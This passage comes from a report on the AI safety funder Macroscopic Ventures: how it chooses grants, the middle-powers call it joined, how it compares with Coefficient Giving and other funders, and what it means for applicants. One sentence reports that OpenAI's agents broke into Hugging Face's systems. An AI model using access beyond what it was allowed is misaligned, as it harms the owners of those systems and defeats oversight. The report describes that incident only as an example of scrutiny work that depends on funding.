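3. Some of those systems would have to avoid a conflict that they would otherwise have had.

The third step is nearly impossible to observe. No s-risk of the kind Macroscopic fears has ever happened, so another year without one is almost no evidence about the value of its grants. Progress on AI welfare is even harder to measure, because researchers disagree about whether any AI systems suffer and so can't count how many a policy has helped.

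It is more realistic to expect evidence for the second step, such as a developer publishing a change to its training that followed from a funded paper, or a legislature adopting a clause that a grantee drafted. There seems to be no public example of either that can be traced to a Macroscopic grant. The joint call on multi-agent safety comes closest, since it has brought in other funders, but its projects have not produced anything yet.

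This doesn't prove that the grants failed, because basic research often takes many years to become useful. A funder that demanded quick, measurable effects would end up avoiding the neglected problems that Macroscopic wants to work on. The outcomes of the grants are mostly still unknown.

### How Macroscopic chooses grants

Macroscopic normally looks for grantees itself. Anyone can email proposals, but Macroscopic does not respond to most of them, according to Manifund. Its grants range from $100,000 to $15 million.

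The team is small for the amount it planned to give in 2026. Macroscopic listed 17 staff on November 1, 2026. Its only named AI programme, AI governance, had one grants director. Macroscopic also had three grants associates, one of whom worked on animal welfare. It isn't clear from the job titles who gives final approval, but a handful of people must do most of the work of finding and assessing projects.

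This approach saves applicants from writing proposals that have little chance, and it lets staff look for gaps that nobody has applied to fill. But staff are more likely to find people they know or who belong to the same circles. That matters more at Macroscopic than at many foundations, because its priorities come from a small community of writers, several of whom have worked together. Staff might never hear of someone with a good objection to those priorities.

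Outsiders can't easily check whether this happens. Manifund's table omits the number of grants Macroscopic made in 2025, and the public lists of its past grantees include few amounts. Most of the public amounts come from the recipients.

### The middle powers call

In 2026 Macroscopic collaborated on a public request for proposals run by the Astralis Foundation, a British nonprofit that pools money from more than a dozen donors. The request concerned "middle powers", countries such as Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Singapore that have real influence over AI but are unlikely to build the most advanced systems first.

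Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* starts from the view that AI will probably be able to automate AI research within a decade, and perhaps much sooner. Progress could then become extremely fast. Whoever controlled the systems, whether a state, a company or a small group, might gain power that nobody else could check. This part of the argument is closest to Macroscopic's concern with misuse.

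Astralis thinks the first such systems will almost certainly be American or Chinese, but that other countries can influence them. Some host essential parts of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Others have capital, large markets or skilled officials, or could act as neutral inspectors of an agreement between the United States and China. Astralis points to precedents such as the EU's AI Act and Britain's AI Safety Institute, which other governments copied.

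The call asked researchers, writers, builders and organisers of meetings for projects under five headings:

- helping middle powers recognise what is at stake
- building their leverage
- using that leverage to make AI safer
- helping the great powers coordinate
- bringing more people into the field

Governments might not use their leverage for safety. A country that controls a vital component might prefer to trade it for cheap access to American models, or for help with its own AI industry. Pressure could also provoke retaliation, or lead the great powers to make the component themselves. Projects that only built leverage could therefore leave the world no safer. Astralis's third and fourth headings address this problem, but research can't guarantee what a government will do with more leverage.

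Astralis expected to award about $10 million, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. Julian Hazell and Oscar Delaney drafted the call, and its six advisers included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the governance researchers Robert Trager and Markus Anderljung.

It is unclear how much of the money came from Macroscopic. Astralis refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees to protect its independence. Manifund's description of this rule does not mention shareholders, so the rule would not obviously exclude a nonprofit that had invested in Anthropic.

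Astralis estimated that a first application would take under an hour for someone who already had a project in mind. It assessed applications as they arrived, and expected to reply within four weeks and make a final decision within eight. The deadline was October 23, 2026, so on that timetable the last applicants should have a decision by December 18.

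## How it compares with Open Philanthropy and other funders

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety for most of the field's history. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures, which supplied more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024. Nonprofits in the field therefore have good reason to ask whether a smaller funder such as Macroscopic offers a real alternative.

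### Annual spending

Manifund's funder bulletin has estimates of what each funder spends on AI safety and how many people it employs for that work:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
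| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million | 2 |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | 1 |

Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Macroscopic was 7.5 percent of Coefficient's size in 2025 ($30 million against $400 million) and would be 10 percent in 2026 ($100 million against $1 billion). Both percentages are probably too high, because Macroscopic's figures cover more than AI safety grants. The EA Forum wiki describes the $30 million as grants, but Macroscopic said in its 2025 job advertisement that it had allocated that sum to "combined grantmaking and impact investing". Its own 2026 figure, "up to $100M", is a ceiling for grants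 and investments across all its areas, including animal welfare.

Suppose Macroscopic deploys $80 million in 2026, puts a quarter of it into investments, and spends a fifth of the rest outside AI. That leaves $48 million for AI safety grants, or 4.8 percent of Coefficient's $1 billion. These proportions are hypothetical because Macroscopic hasn't published a breakdown, but the true figure could easily be half the one in the table.

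Coefficient's figures have problems too. The $400 million counts only grants that it has made public. Coefficient Giving's 2026 job advertisement, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, gives the $1 billion as the expected total for AI and biosecurity together. But in a recruitment post that spring, Coefficient Giving staff expected about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures alone, plus more from other donors they advise. If the advertisement is right and biosecurity takes $300 million, Macroscopic's $48 million would be about 7 percent of the $700 million left for AI.

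Longview's $350 million is an extrapolation. The running total on its website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026, and Manifund doubled that. Some money may also appear in the table twice, because one funder can give through another.

Macroscopic is growing fast on any of these measures. Granted AI, a weaker source, puts its 2024 grants at about $10 million.

### A separate source of money

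Macroscopic doesn't depend on Tuna and Moskovitz, so it could keep funding a grantee if Good Ventures stopped. Many AI safety nonprofits need that protection because a single donor often supplies as much as 80 percent of their income.

A nonprofit with a $2 million budget that gets $1.6 million of it from Good Ventures could pay for only a fifth of its work if Good Ventures left. If Macroscopic had been supplying $600,000 of that $1.6 million, the nonprofit could keep half its work going while it looked for more funding.

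Relying heavily on one donor can do harm even if the donor never leaves. Grantees may avoid research the donor might dislike, and the whole field neglects what the donor overlooks. Some think tanks outside the United States also don't want to appear influenced by an American organisation, which gives a Swiss funder an advantage with them. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, thinks the effective altruism movement has become wary of depending on a single donor (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

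Still, a second funder doesn't always add to total funding. Suppose Coefficient would have given a project the full $2 million it needs. If Macroscopic gives $500,000, Coefficient can give $1.5 million and keep the rest. The project is more secure with two funders, but it has no more money. Coefficient might also be slow to spend the $500,000 it saved. Its staff say that when they are short of grantmakers, money often sits in an account for another year.

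So Macroscopic's money usually does most for projects that Coefficient would not have funded, or would not have got round to.

### A separate judgement

A good organisation can be short of money even if Coefficient Giving thinks well of it. Coefficient staff listed several reasons in the comments on the recruitment post. The organisation may want a wider range of donors, and other donors' money is scarcer than Coefficient's. It may have found a use for more money soon after its last grant. It may be waiting for staff to assess it. Or its extra work may be worthwhile but fall below the return Coefficient requires.

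Only the last of these is a judgement about the work, and another funder might reasonably disagree with it. Macroscopic is more likely to disagree than most, because it gives more weight to preventing suffering. For instance, someone worried about s-risks may see a study of how AI systems make threats as central, even if someone mainly worried about extinction would see it as a side issue.

The two funders' opinions of a particular think tank's quality are probably less independent, because both belong to the effective altruism movement and hear from many of the same people. Julian Hazell, who helped draft the call for proposals on middle powers that Macroscopic joined in 2026, has worked as a grantmaker at Coefficient.

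One argument against having many independent funders is that a bad project needs only one of them to approve it, and that funder may know the least about it. Coefficient's staff say they have private information about some organisations that makes them pessimistic, and they doubt that other funders would back those organisations if they knew more. Funders therefore have a good reason to talk to one another, but if the others simply defer to the largest one, nobody corrects its mistakes.

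Other donors can't learn much from Macroscopic's decisions because it publishes little about them. If it hasn't funded a project, an outsider can't tell whether its staff found a flaw in the project or never heard of it. Coefficient also keeps some grants private, but it publicly lists hundreds of others.

### Work that larger funders leave out

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work, including research on digital minds and much of the community around the forum LessWrong. A grant recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund that year estimated that the affected organisations had access to only about a quarter of the philanthropic money in the field. He thought they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as other organisations to get funding. If so, a donor free to support them could do 1.5 to 3 times as much good per dollar.

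Macroscopic prioritises AI welfare, which falls within the excluded area, but Longview has a fund for digital minds, so researchers have at least one other possible source of funding. The limits apply to Good Ventures' money, not necessarily to that of the other donors Coefficient advises, and they may not be permanent. Moskovitz is one of the first funders of Lightcone Commons, a grant programme that Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, announced in 2026.

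Macroscopic is a small funder in the crowded field of AI governance. Coefficient's governance team alone moved more than $140 million in 2025, over four times what Macroscopic allocated in total that year. Longview Philanthropy describes American AI policy as one of its main priorities in *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, a 2026 job advertisement. A governance project that appeals to Macroscopic will often appeal to Coefficient or Longview too.

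Longview Philanthropy partly shares Macroscopic's concern about malevolent or fanatical rulers. Its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* starts from the fear that a global regime built with AI might never fall. Longview thinks key steps towards such a regime could plausibly happen within five years. It offers grants for projects and separate funding for people's careers.

A proposal to prevent AI-assisted coups could go to either Longview or Macroscopic. Longview is concerned that a small group might control everyone else, whatever its members are like. Macroscopic shares that concern but is also interested in what the members would be like, so a study of sadistic traits in political leaders fits it better.

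S-risk research has the fewest other sources of funding, since none of the larger funders in the table seems to have made it a main priority. The usual worry about concentrated funding therefore applies to Macroscopic in this field. If it changed its priorities or lost much of its money, s-risk researchers might struggle to replace its grants. They also have a strong incentive to choose questions that Macroscopic's staff find interesting.

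### Few people, many subjects

Macroscopic doesn't have unusually few staff for its budget. If it spent the full $100 million, each of its eight AI safety staff would account for $12.5 million, compared with about $14 million at Coefficient. The bigger difficulty is that those eight people cover subjects as different as the game theory of AI systems, the science of consciousness, chip controls and the psychology of tyrants. Coefficient's governance team, by contrast, was recruiting separate specialists in China, American policy and information security.

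Even with 70 people, Coefficient Giving describes staff, not money, as its biggest constraint. It has responded by looking for projects itself. In January 2026 it closed its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance so that staff could spend more time identifying gaps. Staff then recruit founders to fill those gaps, which takes far more work per dollar than assessing applications.

Macroscopic already worked this way, so it does little to replace what applicants lost when Coefficient's call closed, which was a way to be considered without already knowing the funder.

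### Shared dependence on AI companies

Several funders in the table owe part of their wealth to the same few companies. Macroscopic, Moskovitz and Tallinn all invested early in Anthropic, and most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. Much of Moskovitz's fortune comes from Facebook, now Meta, which also develops AI.

Shared exposure to AI shares weakens the protection that a second funder provides. Suppose a nonprofit gets half its income from each of two funders, and each has a 20 percent chance of withdrawing within a few years. If their reasons are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. If both would withdraw only because of the same crash in AI shares, the chance of losing both is 20 percent. Real funders fall in between, because most have other assets and can spend savings in a bad year.

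*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) applies the point to independent scrutiny of AI companies. Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. If AI valuations fell, groups that do this work could lose income even though the systems they examine would be no safer.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has projected that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market. He presents the figure, which covers all causes, as the output of a model.

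Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a new public benefit fund, and it also matches employees' gifts of shares.

Little of this money is available yet. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day, but Pollard writes that many can't sell or give away most of their holdings until next spring.

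OpenAI has delayed its stock market listing. In August, its finance chief told staff that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, published on December 1, 2026, reports that OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027. Investors had shown less interest than the company hoped, so it also cut the valuation it was seeking in a private fundraising round from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

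Even a small part of the new money could exceed Macroscopic's funding. If Anthropic's co-founders spent their $112 billion evenly over 20 years and gave 2 percent of it to AI safety, that would be $112 million a year, more than the maximum Macroscopic planned to deploy across all causes in 2026. They may choose other causes, and at least one of them plans to donate to Trump Accounts, an American savings programme for children.

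Macroscopic's budget will probably also grow if it still holds its Anthropic shares. It told job applicants in 2026 that it expected to deploy "significantly more capital" in later years. It could therefore catch up somewhat with Coefficient while becoming a smaller part of the field.

That would matter most in governance, where new donors are likely to find plenty of established groups to support. They seem less likely to start with s-risks, which few people have heard of. New donors will also need advice. Coefficient's staff say that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety over the next several years, but very few people can find and check projects for them. Berger doesn't expect Coefficient to be overwhelmingly dominant. If Macroscopic explained its grants publicly, it could influence much more money than its own.

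### What this means for applicants

Macroscopic is a good prospect for a project on s-risks, AI welfare, conflict between AI systems, or the misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, if the project needs at least $100,000, the bottom of Macroscopic's usual range. General research on making AI models follow instructions is a weaker fit unless it bears on one of those subjects. For governance work, Coefficient and Longview have far more money and are worth approaching first.

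Other funders are a better fit than Macroscopic for people who need less than $100,000. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, although it is in transition and may be slow. Manifund can pay within days. It made 234 grants in 2025 from about $6 million, an average of roughly $26,000.

Manifund lists no general application route for Macroscopic. There are three realistic ways to reach it:

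- **An introduction.** Since staff mostly find grantees themselves, a recommendation from a current grantee or another funder is probably the best start.
- **A joint call.** The middle powers call, which Astralis Foundation ran with Macroscopic, has closed, and Macroscopic doesn't appear to have announced another.
- **An email.** Most emailed proposals get no reply, so nobody should delay other applications while waiting for one.

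The "expression of interest" that Macroscopic Ventures invites on job sites is for people who want to work there, not for grant applicants.

An email may not go straight to a specialist, because Macroscopic's 2025 advertisement assigned general enquiries to its operations manager. The first few lines should therefore tell someone outside the field what the project is, which of Macroscopic's priorities it serves, how much it costs and who else is paying.

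Applicants also benefit from explaining why a larger funder isn't covering the cost. A project that Coefficient supports but that wants a second donor calls for a different decision from one that Coefficient turned down, and Macroscopic may be able to check either claim with Coefficient. After a rejection, it helps to ask whether the reason was the quality of the work, a rule about the subject or a lack of staff time. A project that Good Ventures excludes because of its subject has the strongest case for Macroscopic's money.
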